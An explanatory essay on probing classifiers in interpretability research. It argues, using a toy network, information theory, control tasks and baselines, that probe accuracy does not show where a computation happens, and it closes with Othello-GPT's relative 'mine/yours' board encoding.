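# Probes and the Location of a Neural Network's Algorithm

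## What is the difference between a concept in the network and a concept in the probe?

A probe is a small model trained to read a concept from the internal numbers of a larger neural network. The concept might be the part of speech of a word, the truth of a statement or the colour of a disc on a game board. Nobody can make sense of those numbers by looking at them, and a probe is an easy way to find out what information they carry. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, recounts how researchers catalogued many such findings between about 2016 and 2019.

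When a probe succeeds, the network may have computed the concept on the way to its output, or it may hold only the information from which the probe computed the concept. The probe can be equally accurate in both cases, so its accuracy alone doesn't show whether the researcher has learned something about the network or merely trained a second model to solve a problem.

### Layers, activations and probes

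A neural network turns an input into an output through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by weights that were fixed during training, adds up the results, and usually passes the sums through a nonlinear function such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The numbers a layer outputs are called its activations, or hidden state, and they vary with the input.

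Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits its input into tokens (words, pieces of words or, for a board game, moves) and carries one list of activations for each token. Every layer has two parts. Attention brings in information from other tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) then processes each token's list on its own. Neither part replaces the list. Each adds its output to it, so that after two layers, leaving normalisation aside, the activations are

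h₂ = h₀ + A₁ + M₁ + A₂ + M₂

where h₀ is the token's starting list and the A and M terms are the outputs of attention and MLP. This running sum is the residual stream. It has an awkward consequence for probing: whatever an early layer adds can still be there at a late layer, whether or not anything in between reads it.

*Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) describes the standard procedure. The researcher freezes a trained network, runs it on many inputs, records the activations at one layer, and labels each record with the true value of the concept. The researcher then trains a probe to predict the label from the record and measures its accuracy on new records. A linear probe only computes a weighted sum of the activations, while a nonlinear probe has at least one hidden layer of its own and can combine them in ways that a weighted sum can't. If either kind of probe succeeds, the concept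 is decodable from that layer.

A probe can decode a concept that the network does not use. A network uses a concept if the concept's value in the activations affects the output through the network's own later layers. Probe accuracy cannot establish this because, as Belinkov points out, the researcher trains the probe separately and the measurement leaves out the network's own task. An intervention can help. The researcher changes some activations in the middle of a run, lets the remaining layers run, and observes the effect on the output. The researcher may remove a component or a direction (an ablation) or swap in activations from a run on another input (an interchange intervention).

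### Three ways for a probe to succeed

When a probe predicts a concept well, the network may compute the concept and use it. Or it may compute the concept, leaving the value in the activations, but no later layer uses it. Or the network may hold only information from which the probe computes the concept.

A network small enough to check by hand shows how easily the information needed to compute a concept can be mistaken for the concept itself. It takes two bits, a and b, keeps both in its hidden layer, and outputs a. The concept is "a equals b", and the four possible inputs are equally likely.

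| a | b | "a equals b" | Network's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | true | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | false | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | false | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | true | 1 |

A linear probe on the hidden layer computes w₁a + w₂b + c and outputs "equal" when the result is positive. No such probe can classify all four inputs correctly. The two inputs where the bits agree require c > 0 and w₁ + w₂ + c > 0, which add to w₁ + w₂ + 2c > 0. The two inputs where the bits differ require w₂ + c ≤ 0 and w₁ + c ≤ 0, which add to w₁ + w₂ + 2c ≤ 0, a contradiction. A probe can get three right, for instance by outputting "equal" only when a + b is below one half, so the best score is 75%.

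A probe with one hidden layer scores 100%. Two hidden units, ReLU(a − b) and ReLU(b − a), are enough, since their sum is 0 when the bits agree and 1 when they differ. But the probe does that subtraction, and nothing in the network compares the bits.

An intervention can show that the network doesn't use the comparison. Changing b in the hidden layer flips whether "a equals b" is true, but never changes the output. Changing a flips it too, but also changes the output, because the output is a. A researcher who changed only a would wrongly conclude that the network uses the comparison.

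We can make the toy network compute the concept by adding an earlier layer that compares the bits and a third hidden unit that stores the answer. If the output layer gives that unit a weight of zero, the network computes "a equals b" without using it, and a linear probe scores 100%. If the output layer instead depends on the new unit and not on a, the network uses the concept, and the linear probe still scores 100%. No probe on that hidden layer can distinguish the two networks, because their hidden activations are identical.

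Belinkov reports a common view that linear probes reveal features the network uses, while complex probes risk inferring features it does not use. The toy example only partly supports this view. A linear probe did fail on equality, which the network doesn't compute. But a linear probe on the original hidden layer would have scored 100% on the concept "at least one bit is 1" by checking whether a + b exceeds one half, and the network doesn't compute that either.

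Trained transformers can contain something close to a concept that is computed but unused. In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) trained two-layer models on strings of nested brackets, where predicting a closing bracket requires finding the most recent bracket that is still open. Probes could decode the nesting depth, with a correlation of about 0.67 between predicted and true depth on the harder versions of the task. Removing the depth directions did not reduce these models' accuracy. Blocking the single attention link from a closing bracket to its matching opening bracket reduced accuracy on widely separated pairs by 0.967 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.014 for blocking a random link.

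The example is mixed. Sharma and colleagues also intervened on the numbers from which attention computes its weights, and the results indicate that the depth and distance directions help steer attention. Depth is also just the number of opening brackets minus the number of closing ones, a sum that a probe could finish computing.

Larger models show a similar gap. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) reports that the internal features of a language model most closely aligned with a truthfulness probe need not be the ones that drive the model's answers. When features were chosen by how active they were as well as by their alignment, removing them changed the model's behaviour nearly three times as often as when they were chosen by alignment alone.

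### Why decodability is cheap

The toy network's hidden layer preserved its whole input. Real networks come surprisingly close to doing the same, and we can use information theory to work out what this implies for probes.

Mutual information measures how much one quantity reveals about another. For a concept T and activations R it is

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

that is, the uncertainty about T, in bits, minus the uncertainty that remains for someone who knows R. The data-processing inequality states that processing can never increase this quantity. Activations are a function of the input S, so for every concept

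I(T; R) ≤ I(T; S)

In the toy network, the two hidden bits carry one bit of information about whether a equals b. The output, which is a alone, carries none, so no probe on it can do better than chance.

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, applied the inequality to BERT, an early transformer language model. They added that if no two sentences produce the same activations, the sentence is a function of the activations. The inequality then also holds in the opposite direction, so the two sides are equal. Under this assumption, BERT's activations contain exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence does, and we can know this before training any probe.

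A model with one hidden layer can represent practically any function if it has enough hidden units, so a strong enough probe with enough data can recover anything that the input determines. Pimentel and colleagues concluded that a perfect probe "provides insights about language and not about the actual representations".

In 2020 the claim that different inputs give different activations was an assumption. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) has since proved it, under mild conditions, for decoder-only transformers, in which each token's activations depend only on that token and the ones before it. The proof uses the squared distance between the last-token activations of two different prompts. This distance changes very smoothly as the weights vary (it is a real-analytic function of them). Such a function is either zero everywhere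 or zero only on a set so thin that randomly drawn weights have probability zero of landing in it. The proof rules out the first case by constructing weights that give the two prompts different activations. It also shows that gradient descent training, over any finite number of updates, almost surely does not move the weights onto the thin set.

Experiments were consistent with the theorem. Nikolaou and colleagues made about 5 billion comparisons among the activations of 100,000 prompts and found no two alike. They also recovered 100 prompts exactly from the activations of GPT-2 Small, a small language model. Their algorithm works through a prompt one position at a time, running candidate tokens through the network until one produces activations that match the recorded ones.

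This doesn't make the information easy to extract. In the first layer of the language model Llama-3.1-8B, the closest pair of prompts were only 0.001 apart. According to *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026), the difficulty is computing the input efficiently, since the theorem already guarantees that there is only one right answer.

The data-processing argument is limited here too, because it covers how much information there is but not how hard it is to extract. *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (2021) stresses that BERT's activations contain no more information than the original sentence, yet are much more useful to other models. Making information easier to extract is a large part of what a network does, so a weak probe's success can still be evidence about the network in a way that an unlimited probe's success cannot. *Pareto Probing* (2020) accepts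 that accuracy alone reveals only facts about the sentence, and argues for judging a probe by both its accuracy and its complexity.

In practice, probes succeed very often. *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* (2026), a study of arithmetic in three language models, found that probes could decode 1,445 of 1,620 candidate cases (89%). The activation directions for most pairs of concepts also overlapped more than expected by chance, in part because related concepts depend on the same digits. A probe for one concept may therefore be picking up another. A probe can also succeed at too many layers to locate anything. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) reports that a probe on Chameleon-7B, a model that handles both text and images, told different tasks apart at every layer, while interventions had their largest effect at one early layer.

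### Why Othello is a sharp case

Othello is a board game in which two players place black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board. The game starts with four discs in the centre, and Black moves first. On each move, a player places one disc on an empty square to outflank one or more opposing discs, which means enclosing them in an unbroken horizontal, vertical or diagonal line between the new disc and another of the player's own colour. The enclosed discs then flip to that colour. Under the World Othello Federation's *Official rules for the game Othello*, a player must move if they can flip a disc and otherwise forfeits the turn.

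For example, suppose Black starts with discs on D4 and E5, and White with discs on D5 and E4. Black opens at C5, which encloses the white disc on D5 and turns it black. White now has three legal replies, C4, C6 and E6. Playing C6 turns D5 white again, while the other two leave it black. The record "C5, C6" therefore determines the colour of D5 without listing that square.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, on records of this kind, with the sole task of predicting a legal next move. Its input was only the moves, without the rules or the board. The vocabulary had 60 tokens, one for each square except the four in the centre. It had no token for a forfeited turn, so even whose turn it is can depend on which moves came before.

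Whether a square is occupied is easy to read from such a record, because a weighted sum can check whether the square's token has appeared. Colour is harder to read, because the effect of a move on one square depends on which discs lie on the others. As Li and colleagues note, the state of the board is in general a nonlinear function of the moves, though a program that computes it is easy to write.

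This makes the board hard to attribute to the network or the probe. The moves completely determine the board, so any layer that preserves the moves also preserves the board, in the sense of the data-processing argument. A simple program can derive the board from the moves, so a nonlinear probe might learn to derive at least part of it. But the board also determines which moves are legal, so it would not be surprising if training had led the network to compute it. Li and colleagues found that nonlinear probes read the board far more accurately than linear ones, but the toy network produces the same pattern without computing anything like the board. In an online discussion of Othello-GPT, one commenter explained that the researchers also needed interventions because, without them, the probe "could just be computing the board state itself".

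## How much of a probe's accuracy comes from the probe or the input?

Before Othello-GPT, researchers who probed language models for grammar faced a simpler form of the worry that a probe computes the answer itself. Most words nearly always have the same part of speech, so a probe could score well by recognising each word and remembering its usual tag, whatever else the activations contained.

### Random labels

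Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much a probe can achieve by memorising. Their control task keeps the sentences and the list of 45 part-of-speech tags, but gives each distinct word a tag drawn at random. "Dog" might become a past-tense verb, and it then stays one in every sentence. Another probe of the same design trains on these labels. Grammar is no help to it: it has to identify the word from the activations and recall which tag the word drew. Hewitt and Liang then compute

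selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

They probed ELMo, a 2018 language model that reads each sentence in both directions through two recurrent layers. These are their percentages for the first recurrent layer:

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
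| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

With 1,000 hidden units, the probe gained 0.1 points on the real tags and more than 20 points on the random ones. Hewitt and Liang also tried a harder task, finding the word that each word grammatically depends on. In the control version, a randomly chosen rule assigned each word to itself, or to the first or last word of the sentence. A probe with one hidden layer was slightly more accurate on the control task (93.0%) than on the real one (92.3%).

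Barez and colleagues explain that low selectivity leaves it unclear whether the probe relied on the concept or on something spurious. They also take high selectivity to mean that the activations genuinely encode the concept, which seems too generous. The control task only tests how well a probe can memorise a list of words, and a probe that does this badly may still be able to compute the concept. The probe that computed "a equals b" in the toy network needed only two hidden units, so a ten-unit probe has more than enough for that computation.

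Hewitt and Liang found errors that seem to come from a probe's own computation. In names such as "Environmental Systems Co.", the large nonlinear probe often tagged "Systems" as a plural proper noun, while the linear probe more often gave the correct singular tag. They suggest that the nonlinear probe itself combined separate signs that the word was plural and that it was part of a name.

The subtraction also assumes that accuracy on random labels comes from the probe, but activations that make words easy to identify raise it too. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) encountered this problem with a method that reads concepts out through prompts to the model. The method scored 74.48% on random tags, only about 20 points below its score on real ones, which made it look like the least selective method in the comparison. Other tests in the same paper suggested the opposite ranking.

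A control task also helps only if the researcher has correctly guessed which shortcut a probe might use. Belinkov notes that random word labels suit properties of words, but that the right control for properties of whole sentences is less clear. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) controls for position instead. Its probes predict whether transplanting a hidden state from a model's written-out reasoning will recover the right answer. Early states succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting a state's position. One control therefore shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes at the main layers scored higher than this control. With LLaMA 3.1 8B, their average lead was 0.284, and with Qwen 2.5 7B it was 0.263. On this measure, 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

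### Random networks

Another baseline keeps the real labels but replaces the network with a randomly weighted one. Hewitt and Liang ran ELMo's trained word embeddings (the initial list of numbers for each word) through an untrained recurrent layer. A linear probe on the result identified parts of speech with 96.3% accuracy, compared with 96.6% for ELMo's second trained layer.

The random layer has learned no grammar, but it mixes each word with its neighbours and keeps the information about both, so the probe can learn the grammar itself. This is unsurprising given the proof by Nikolaou and colleagues that transformers almost surely preserve the whole prompt, even when untrained.

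If a probe does equally well on a random network, its accuracy isn't evidence that training taught the network the concept, though the trained network may still have learned it. The linear probe's selectivity was 31.4 on ELMo's second layer and 20.6 on the random layer. Words were harder to identify from the trained activations, so the probe probably relied on something else there, perhaps grammar.

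Higher accuracy on the trained network than on the random one isn't conclusive either. On the task of finding grammatical dependencies, the simplest type of probe scored 89.7% on ELMo's first layer and 79.9% on the random one. Training had evidently made the dependencies easier to extract, but it could have done this by making the relevant features clearer and leaving the probe to combine them. Both networks also started from trained embeddings, so the comparison doesn't measure what the embeddings had learned.

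### The dispute over probe size

Control tasks push researchers towards weak probes. Pimentel and colleagues argue for the strongest probe one can train, because they take the purpose of probing to be measuring information. A probe assigns a probability to each possible value of the concept T. Its average log loss on activations R, written H_q(T | R), cannot be lower than the uncertainty that really remains, H(T | R). So

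I(T; R) ≥ H(T) − H_q(T | R)

A better probe brings the right-hand side closer to the true mutual information and, given enough test data, never exceeds it. On this view, weakening the probe only makes the measurement worse. Pimentel and colleagues also object to selectivity. A lookup table solves the control task for every word in the training data, so choosing probes for their selectivity favours ones that are bad at memorising. They object to this because memorising words is part of knowing a language.

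They still wanted a baseline, so they compared the activations with a version stripped of context:

gain = I(T; R) − I(T; c(R))

where c reduces each activation to the word it came from. They estimated the gain for a multilingual version of BERT in eleven languages, using fastText, a set of word vectors that ignore context, as the stripped version. For parts of speech the estimate was positive in only five languages. For grammatical relations it was positive in all eleven, but at most 12% of the total uncertainty.

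A true gain can never be negative, because discarding context cannot add information. The estimates were negative because the probes, given limited training data, had learned less from BERT's activations than from fastText. So estimates meant to measure only information also depended on how easy it was to extract. Pimentel and colleagues draw a similar lesson and call for a rigorous definition of ease of extraction. According to Belinkov, later work found their criterion and selectivity to be almost equivalent, in theory and in experiments.

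Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, charge the probe for its complexity. Suppose that Alice and Bob both have the activations, but only Alice has the labels, and she wants to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. A good probe shortens the message, since she only has to correct its predictions. But Bob needs the probe too, so the full cost is

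description length = bits for the probe + bits for the labels, given the probe

Voita and Titov calculate this in two ways. With the variational code, Alice sends the probe's weights, using fewer bits for those that need less precision. With the online code, she sends no weights. She first sends a small block of labels without using a probe. Both sides train the same probe on that block, and Alice uses it to encode the next one. They then retrain on everything sent so far and repeat the process. The whole message is shorter when the probe can learn from few examples.

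The length of the variational code distinguishes real tags from random ones even where accuracy does not. On ELMo's embedding layer, a probe with two hidden layers scored 93.7% on real tags and 96.3% on random ones, so its selectivity was negative, but the code took 163 kilobits for the real tags and 267 for the random ones. On the first recurrent layer, it took 85 kilobits for the real tags and 470 for the random ones. The method also removes unneeded hidden units from the probe. On the first recurrent layer, a probe that started with two hidden layers of 1,000 units each kept 55 and 35 units for the real tags, compared with 272 and 260 for the random ones.

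In a separate set of experiments, trained networks also usually gave shorter codes than random ones. For parts of speech at the first recurrent layer, the trained network's code was 209 kilobits and the random network's was 273. At the second layer, however, on the task of deciding whether two phrases refer to the same thing, the variational code was slightly longer for the trained network (56.8 against 54.3), though the online code was shorter (55 against 65).

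Description length measures how simple the relation between activations and a concept is. It is more useful than accuracy for our purposes, but a short code can still contain a calculation. For example, the rule for "a equals b" takes very few bits to send.

### What the activations add

Researchers often train one probe on the activations and another on a baseline such as the word embeddings, then subtract the baseline's score from the first probe's. The difference can be very misleading. Suppose some activations encode only the cases where a word does not have its usual part of speech. A probe on these activations alone would do worse than a probe on the word embeddings, so the subtraction would wrongly suggest that the activations contain nothing of interest.

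Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, give the baseline to both probes. One receives the baseline B alone and the other receives B together with the activations R. The difference estimates

I_V(R → T | B) = H_V(T | B) − H_V(T | B, R)

Here V is a chosen family of probes, such as linear probes, and H_V is the lowest average log loss a probe in V can achieve. Restricting the family makes this a measure of usable information. For example, an encrypted document and its plain text have the same mutual information with the document's topic, but a simple probe can predict the topic much better from the plain text.

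With separate probes, ELMo's advantage over word embeddings in predicting parts of speech fell from 0.20 bits at the first recurrent layer to 0.16 at the second, but with conditional probing it fell only from 0.22 to 0.20. In RoBERTa, a transformer, the information about parts of speech that faded in the later layers was the part already available from the word alone.

Conditional probing can still credit the activations with a computation that the probe performs. Suppose the baseline is the toy network's bit a, the activations contain only bit b, and the concept is "a equals b". A probe on a alone is right half the time, while a nonlinear probe given both bits is always right. The activations therefore get credit for the entire concept, even though the probe compares the bits.

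None of these methods can show that a network uses a concept. Like plain accuracy, they leave out the network's later layers, so they could not distinguish the two toy networks with identical hidden activations. In *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026) still use selectivity to measure the decodability of 12 concepts in two Pythia language models, but they warn that decodability does not imply that a model relies on a concept. Belinkov describes experiments that support this. Researchers trained models on data in which a property never varied, so it could not help with the task, yet probes could still learn to predict the property.

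### Floor, ceiling and headroom

Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, points out that a raw probe score has no fixed meaning, and proposes reading it against two reference points. Let T be the quantity the probe predicts, I the full input to the network, and O some simpler information contained in it, which the researcher chooses before looking at the probe's score. For a numerical target, the usual score is R², the share of the target's variance that a predictor accounts for. Garg defines

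floor = 1 − E[Var(T | O)] / Var(T)

ceiling = 1 − E[Var(T | I)] / Var(T)

headroom = ceiling − floor

normalised score = (probe score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The floor is the best score possible from the simple information, and the ceiling is the best possible from everything the network received. Activations are a function of the input, so no probe on them can beat the ceiling. But a probe can score below the floor, in which case its score is no evidence that the activations contain more than the simple information. For categories such as true and false, Garg uses accuracy instead of R².

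Garg probed scGPT, a model trained on gene activity in single cells, for a quantity that depends partly on how much a gene's activity varies between cells and partly on how thoroughly the laboratory sequenced each cell. The probe scored 0.81 on one dataset and 0.57 on another. But sequencing depth alone gave a floor of 0.60 on the first and 0.13 on the second, while the ceiling was 0.97 on both. The normalised scores were 0.57 and 0.52, so the probes recovered similar shares of the range between floor and ceiling.

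When there is hardly any headroom, even a high probe score is uninformative. Suppose the target T depends on the simple information O and a hidden quantity Z, so that T = f(O, Z), and the rest of the input, X, is evidence about Z. Headroom is then the variance, given O, of how much X changes the best prediction of T, averaged over O and divided by Var(T). Garg proves two bounds on it.

*Weak target sensitivity.* If T hardly depends on Z, learning Z cannot improve the prediction much, and the floor rises towards the ceiling:

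headroom ≤ E[L(O)² · Var(Z | O)] / Var(T)

where L(O) is the fastest rate at which T can change with Z.

*Weak identification.* If X reveals little about Z, the network has no way to learn it, and the ceiling falls towards the floor:

headroom ≤ M² · I(X; Z | O) / (2 · Var(T))

where M is the most that Z can change T, and the mutual information is in natural units.

Garg tested the method on small transformers trained to combine the results of 32 studies. The input gave each study's estimate and its sampling variance σᵢ². The true effects also varied between studies, with a hidden variance τ² that the network had to infer. The correct weight for a study is 1/(σᵢ² + τ²), and the probe's target was the logarithm of the sum of these weights. The sampling variances were the simple information.

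When Garg switched to noisier studies, the probe's score on the largest model fell from 0.64 to 0.40. Most of the loss came from weak identification, meaning that τ² was harder to infer from the data. The ceiling fell from 0.82 to 0.47, while the floor rose only from 0.01 to 0.09. The normalised score was 0.78 before the change and 0.82 after it. Conditional probing, which has no ceiling, would have been misleading here because its gain fell from 0.58 to 0.31, making the activations seem worse.

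### Places, truth and users

Garg then computed floors for several well-known probes on Llama-2 models, using only the models' input text. The floors for place names used counts of every sequence of two to four characters, and those for truth and user attributes also used words and word pairs. Where the table gives two values, they are for a smaller and a larger model. Scores for places are R², and the rest are accuracies.

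| What the probe predicts | Floor | Published probe | Normalised score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinates, world | 0.61 | 0.88 / 0.91 | 0.70 / 0.77 |
| Coordinates, United States | 0.46 | 0.80 / 0.86 | 0.63 / 0.75 |
| Coordinates, New York City | 0.33 | 0.22 / 0.36 | −0.17 / 0.04 |
| Truth, from number comparisons to translations | 0.49 | 0.97 / 0.97 | 0.94 / 0.94 |
| Truth, from cities to negated translations | 0.50 | 0.96 / 0.99 | 0.92 / 0.98 |
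| User's age | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.11 |
| User's gender | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.27 |
| User's education | 0.97 | 0.96 | −0.24 |
| User's socioeconomic status | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.14 |

The coordinate probes come from Gurnee and Tegmark, who reported in 2024 that Llama-2 represents where places are. The spelling of place names alone accounts for a surprising amount of the probes' scores, but at the scale of the world or the United States, the probes achieve most of the possible improvement over a spelling-only baseline. In New York City, where names often include a borough or a number, the better of the two probes scores within the baseline's margin of error, so the scores there are not evidence that the model contains a map of the city.

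How much a truth probe's accuracy shows depends largely on whether the probe is tested on a new kind of statement. Marks and Tegmark trained probes on simple true and false sentences. When the sentences compared two numbers, they could be classified from their wording alone with 97% to 99% accuracy, so a probe trained and tested on them shows very little about the activations. But word patterns learned from number comparisons were useless for judging Spanish–English translations, where the published probes still reached 97%. This is much better evidence that the activations contain something beyond wording.

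Probes did worse on other transfers. A text classifier trained on "larger than" statements got every "smaller than" statement wrong, presumably because the same pairs of numbers now had the opposite answer. The probe on the 13-billion-parameter model was right only 7% of the time, about what one would expect if it too were tracking the numbers rather than the truth. The probe on the 70-billion-parameter model scored 55%, close to chance. Garg does not normalise these scores, because a floor far below chance means only that the cues have reversed.

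The user-attribute probes had the smallest advantage over a classifier given only the words of the conversation. Chen and colleagues trained the probes to read a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from a chatbot's activations, but the text-only classifier did about as well on all four. The conversations were role-plays written to make the attribute apparent. The probes' high scores therefore can't show whether the chatbot forms an internal representation of its user. Because the text-only classifier left so little room for improvement, the normalised scores are also unstable, and Garg advises comparing the raw figures instead.

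These normalised scores are all approximate. Garg could not estimate the ceilings and set them to 1, which can only lower a positive score. A better text classifier would raise the floor and lower the score further. For Othello-GPT, the choice of simple information also changes how much of the board a probe appears to recover.

The strength of the decoders matters just as much. In the original toy network, with a as the simple information, the floor for "a equals b" is 50%, the ceiling is 100%, and a nonlinear probe on the hidden layer scores 100%. The normalised score is therefore 1, although the network never compares the bits. The headroom disappears, as it should, only when the floor is computed from both bits with a decoder as strong as the probe.

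The world coordinates pass this test fairly well. The published probes are linear, while Garg tried both linear and nonlinear decoders for the baseline. The probe had not seen the test places before, so it could not have memorised their locations, and their spelling gives only a rough idea of where they are. Llama-2 must have supplied the rest. Such baselines can show at most that the activations make explicit some information that the simple input does not. That information need not be the coordinates themselves, because a probe might assemble them from simpler facts, such as which country a place is in. Gurnee and Tegmark tested this possibility by holding out whole regions.

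## Is the Othello board in the network or in the probe?

Li and colleagues trained Othello-GPT on 20 million games of random legal moves. The network has eight layers, each with eight attention heads, and carries 512 activations for each move. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, put its size at 25.3 million weights, which is tiny for a language model. On new games, its top prediction was illegal in 0.01% of positions, compared with 93.29% before training. For a second network, trained on a much smaller set of games between human players, the figure was 5.17%.

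Othello has far too many possible games for a network to memorise them all, but Li and colleagues also tested for memorisation directly. They removed every game that opened with C5, one of Black's four possible first moves, which cut a quarter of the game tree from the training data. They then trained a new network on 20 million of the remaining games. Its error rate was only 0.02% on move sequences it had never seen, though it may have seen some of the same boards, since different sequences can lead to the same position.

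Checking only the top prediction is a fairly lenient test. Cao and colleagues found that the total probability Othello-GPT gives to illegal moves grows during the game, reaching 7.1% near the end. Garg found that the network's top prediction was legal in 99.94% of positions overall, but in 98.67% of positions just after a player forfeited a turn, which the input doesn't mark. Still, a network that gets this much right must be extracting a lot of information from the moves, and the board would be very useful to extract.

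### The first probes

Li and colleagues trained a separate probe for each square to label it black, white or empty. They did this at every layer, with linear probes and with nonlinear ones that had a single hidden layer, and repeated the whole exercise on a randomly weighted network. These are the percentages of squares that the probes got wrong:

| Probe | Network | Layer 1 | Layer 3 | Layer 5 | Layer 7 | Layer 8 |
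|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Random | 26.7 | 27.6 | 28.3 | 28.7 | 28.9 |
| Linear | Trained | 21.9 | 20.4 | 21.1 | 22.2 | 23.1 |
| Nonlinear | Random | 25.5 | 25.5 | 26.0 | 26.2 | 26.4 |
| Nonlinear | Trained | 11.3 | 4.8 | 2.4 | 1.7 | 4.6 |

Averaged over a game, about 30 of the 64 squares are empty, so a probe that always answered "empty" would be wrong on about 53% of squares. A probe that correctly identified the occupied squares but chose each disc's colour at random would be wrong on half of those, or about 27% of all squares. The probes on the random network had about this error rate, so they apparently detected which squares were occupied and little else. The linear probes on the trained network were not much better.

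The nonlinear result rules out the crudest version of the worry about probes, that the probe works out the board from the moves by itself. Nikolaou and colleagues proved that a random transformer almost surely preserves the whole list of moves, so the probe on the random network had enough information to work out the board. It failed even though it had a hidden layer of its own. A probe of this kind evidently can't learn to play through a game of Othello from a random network's encoding of the moves. The moves also remain available at every layer of the trained network, yet the probe's error fell from 11.3% to 1.7% between the first layer and the seventh. The network must have learned during training to do a good part of the computation.

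The network might still compute only some simpler facts, from which the nonlinear probe then works out the board state. Li and colleagues found that probes with more hidden units were more accurate. That would happen if the probe were doing part of the computation, but it could also happen if larger probes were just better at reading a complicated code. Li and colleagues concluded that the network's representation of the board was essentially nonlinear.

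In *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, Nanda describes how two researchers disagreed before the answer was known. Chris Olah predicted that the probe was computing something on top of a linear representation, while Martin Wattenberg, one of Li's co-authors, thought the representation was truly nonlinear. Nanda leaned towards Olah's view but thought either could be right, because Li and colleagues had also changed the network's moves by editing its activations through the nonlinear probe.

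### Mine and yours

Nanda found the answer by looking at individual neurons. One neuron in layer 5 seemed to respond on odd-numbered moves when D1 was white and E2 was black, and on even-numbered moves when the colours were reversed. This makes sense if the neuron responds whenever D1 belongs to the opponent and E2 to the player about to move, but makes little sense in terms of black and white.

In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) therefore relabelled the squares as mine, yours or empty, where "mine" means the colour of the player to move, and trained new linear probes on Othello-GPT with these labels. The accuracy of these probes rose from about 91% at the earliest layer they probed to 99.6% at the best one. Their linear probes for black, white and empty never got above 75%.

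The relative labels suit the network's task because Othello-GPT has to predict moves for both players, and the rules are the same for both. A single rule about "mine" and "yours" squares covers every turn, whereas absolute labels would require one rule for Black and the same rule with the colors swapped for White.

A move can change one encoding of a square without changing the other. Take the opening from earlier, in which Black plays C5 and turns D5 black. On White's turn, D5 is "yours". If White replies C4, the disc on D5 stays black but becomes "mine", because Black is now to move. If White instead replies C6, the disc flips to white and its label stays "yours".

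We can write the relation between the encodings as a product. Let m be 1 if a disc is mine, −1 if it is yours and 0 if the square is empty. Let s be 1 if Black is to move and −1 if White is. Then

c = s × m

is 1 for a black disc, −1 for a white disc and 0 for an empty square. Suppose that the activations contain m and s, each along its own direction. A linear probe has to give m the same weight on every turn. On Black's turns, a positive m means that the disc is black. On White's turns, it means that the disc is white. Whatever the probe gains from m on one player's turns, it loses on the other's. If both players move equally often, and m is distributed in the same way on both players' turns, the covariance between c and m is

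E[s·m²] − E[s·m]·E[m] = E[s]·E[m²] − E[s]·E[m]² = 0

because s averages to zero. A direction that encodes the relative colour perfectly therefore has no linear relation to the absolute colour at all.

For an occupied square, this is the same problem as "a equals b" in the toy network, because the disc is black when "this disc is mine" and "Black is to move" are both true or both false. Nanda suspects that the original nonlinear probes learned to make this comparison.

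Nanda's first experiments support this explanation. If s causes the linear probe's errors, holding s fixed should remove them, even with the old labels. Nanda trained linear probes for black, white and empty on odd-numbered moves alone, when Black is normally to move, and they were nearly perfect. They also worked fairly well on even-numbered moves once Nanda swapped black and white in their outputs, though less well in the corners of the board. The odd-move and even-move probes had learned almost exactly opposite directions.

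The board was partly in the network and partly in the original probe. The network computed which discs belonged to the player about to move and which belonged to the opponent, and the probe probably did the last step of converting this to black and white.

### Further evidence for the relative encoding

Other researchers have found the same encoding. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that linear probes with relative labels reach accuracies from 90.8% to 99.5% and succeed even on a single-layer Othello-GPT. *MetaOthello* (2026) extends the result to networks trained on altered versions of the game, including some trained on two versions at once, although the probes were less accurate on these mixed networks.

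Nanda and colleagues also found signs of the encoding in the network's own parts. Some attention heads attend only to moves by the player to move, and others only to moves by the opponent, so each head alternates between odd and even positions as the game goes on. Telling occupied squares from empty ones is simpler, and a linear probe could do it with 98.9% accuracy straight after the first layer's attention heads.

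They trained another linear probe to pick out the discs that had flipped on the latest move. Most discs don't flip on any given move, so they scored this probe by F1, which penalises both missed flips and false alarms and has a maximum of 100. The score rose from about 75 at the earliest layer to 97 at the best one.

The linear code for the board seems to exist in only one copy. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) describes a linear probe that was 99.4% accurate after layer 5. The researchers then removed the two directions that the probe used for each square and trained a new linear probe on what was left. The new probe was only 33% accurate, no better than picking one of the three labels at random. This doesn't exclude a second, nonlinear copy, which the new probe would have missed.

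The random-network baseline is less convincing. Nanda and colleagues report that a linear probe on a random network scored between 34% and 37%. But a probe that always predicted "empty" would score about 47%, so a properly trained probe should have scored above 37% even if the activations were useless. The comparison makes the trained network look more impressive than it should. A better baseline is how well one can predict the board from simple facts about the moves.

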